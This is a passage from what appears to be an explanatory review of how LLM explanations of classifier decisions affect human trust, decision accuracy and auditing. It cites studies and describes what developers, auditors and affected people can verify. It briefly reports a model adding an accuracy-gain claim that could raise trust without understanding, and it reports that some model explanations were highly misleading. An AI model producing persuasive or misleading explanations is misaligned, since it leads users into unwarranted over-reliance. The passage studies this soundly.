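The study also doesn't show that people understood the models better, because it didn't test understanding objectively. The text may have increased trust for other reasons. The prompt asked GPT-5.6 Sol to end the text by explaining how the chart helps users, and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. So in the text about product defects, it wrote that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Reading this could increase people's trust even if they didn't understand the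 chart.

More trust is useful only if it helps people tell good predictions from bad ones. Otherwise it can lead people to over-rely on a model, following it even when it is wrong. Truss and colleagues cite research in which people both with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. They also cite work in which people learned faulty reasoning from wrong explanations, even when the accompanying advice was right, and kept using it afterwards.

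*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations improve decisions. The study randomly assigned 1,277 people to receive different kinds of explanation and asked them to judge whether short texts came from a person or an AI. The explanations pointed out features of each text without giving a verdict.

People were right 50.2% of the time without explanations and 51.2% of the time with explanations from an ordinary Qwen model. None of the other standard methods, including one that trained the model on which explanations people preferred, did better than 55.2%. The researchers' own method instead predicts what people will decide after reading an explanation and rewards explanations that should lead to the right decision, which raised accuracy to 63.8%. In a second experiment, where people guessed a politician's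 party from a speech, the same method reached 61.7%, compared with 50.7% without explanations.

This experiment also shows that an LLM can be a poor substitute for human observers. With the explanations collected before training, people were right 51.3% of the time, while a language model standing in for them was right 76.4% of the time. The language model could probably detect AI text without the explanations. When the researchers trained explanations on its decisions instead of people's, human accuracy reached only 55.2%.

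People may have made better decisions with the new explanations because these hinted at the right answer. For AI-written texts, 81.4% of the new explanations pointed to features that suggest AI writing, compared with less than 40% for every other method. An explanation could help in this way without describing how the model reached its decision, so better decisions don't necessarily mean that people understood the model better.

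SHIFT remains the clearest example of a person using an explanation to correct a classifier, because its test measured the classifier's accuracy after the change rather than how well the person felt they understood the features.

### Developers, auditors and people affected by a decision

A developer needs to find recurring errors and fix them without causing new ones. Developers who have a classifier's weights can extract features, edit hidden states and rerun the classifier on as many texts as they like. Explanations from hidden states can then be worth the effort, because developers can use a feature that suggests a problem to test a fix. Self-explanations take little effort to obtain and offer further ideas, which developers can check by editing texts.

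However, a developer who builds on a commercial model may not have access to its weights. SAEfarer, for example, needs the hidden states at a chosen layer for every token. Without them, the developer can edit texts, change the prompt or ask the model for its reasons, but can't ablate a feature inside it.

An auditor is more likely to need evidence about many decisions, such as whether a hiring model responds to race. An auditor who can only submit texts can still measure this by editing applications, and can also calculate the NSG of the model's explanations. To find out whether the model represents race internally, the auditor needs the weights and the exact prompt and model version in use. An open model is an imperfect substitute because two models can give the same answers but depend on different parts of the text.

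An auditor with access to the weights still needs suitable example texts, enough computing power and a way to check that a concept direction represents what its name suggests. If the developer supplies only a list of named features, the auditor has to trust the names.

A person affected by a decision usually wants to know whether the stated reason is true and what would have changed the outcome. They may see only one label and one explanation, and be unable to run the classifier again. A good average NSG offers them limited reassurance, because about 6% to 8% of explanations from the larger models in the table above were highly misleading, and readers can't reliably identify these from the text alone.

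An organisation can still check an individual explanation without inspecting the model's internals. If a lender's classifier rejects an application and cites the applicant's debt, the lender can lower only the debt figure and run the application again. The applicant then learns whether a lower debt would have changed the decision, which is more useful than a list of active features and easier to act on than an untested reason.
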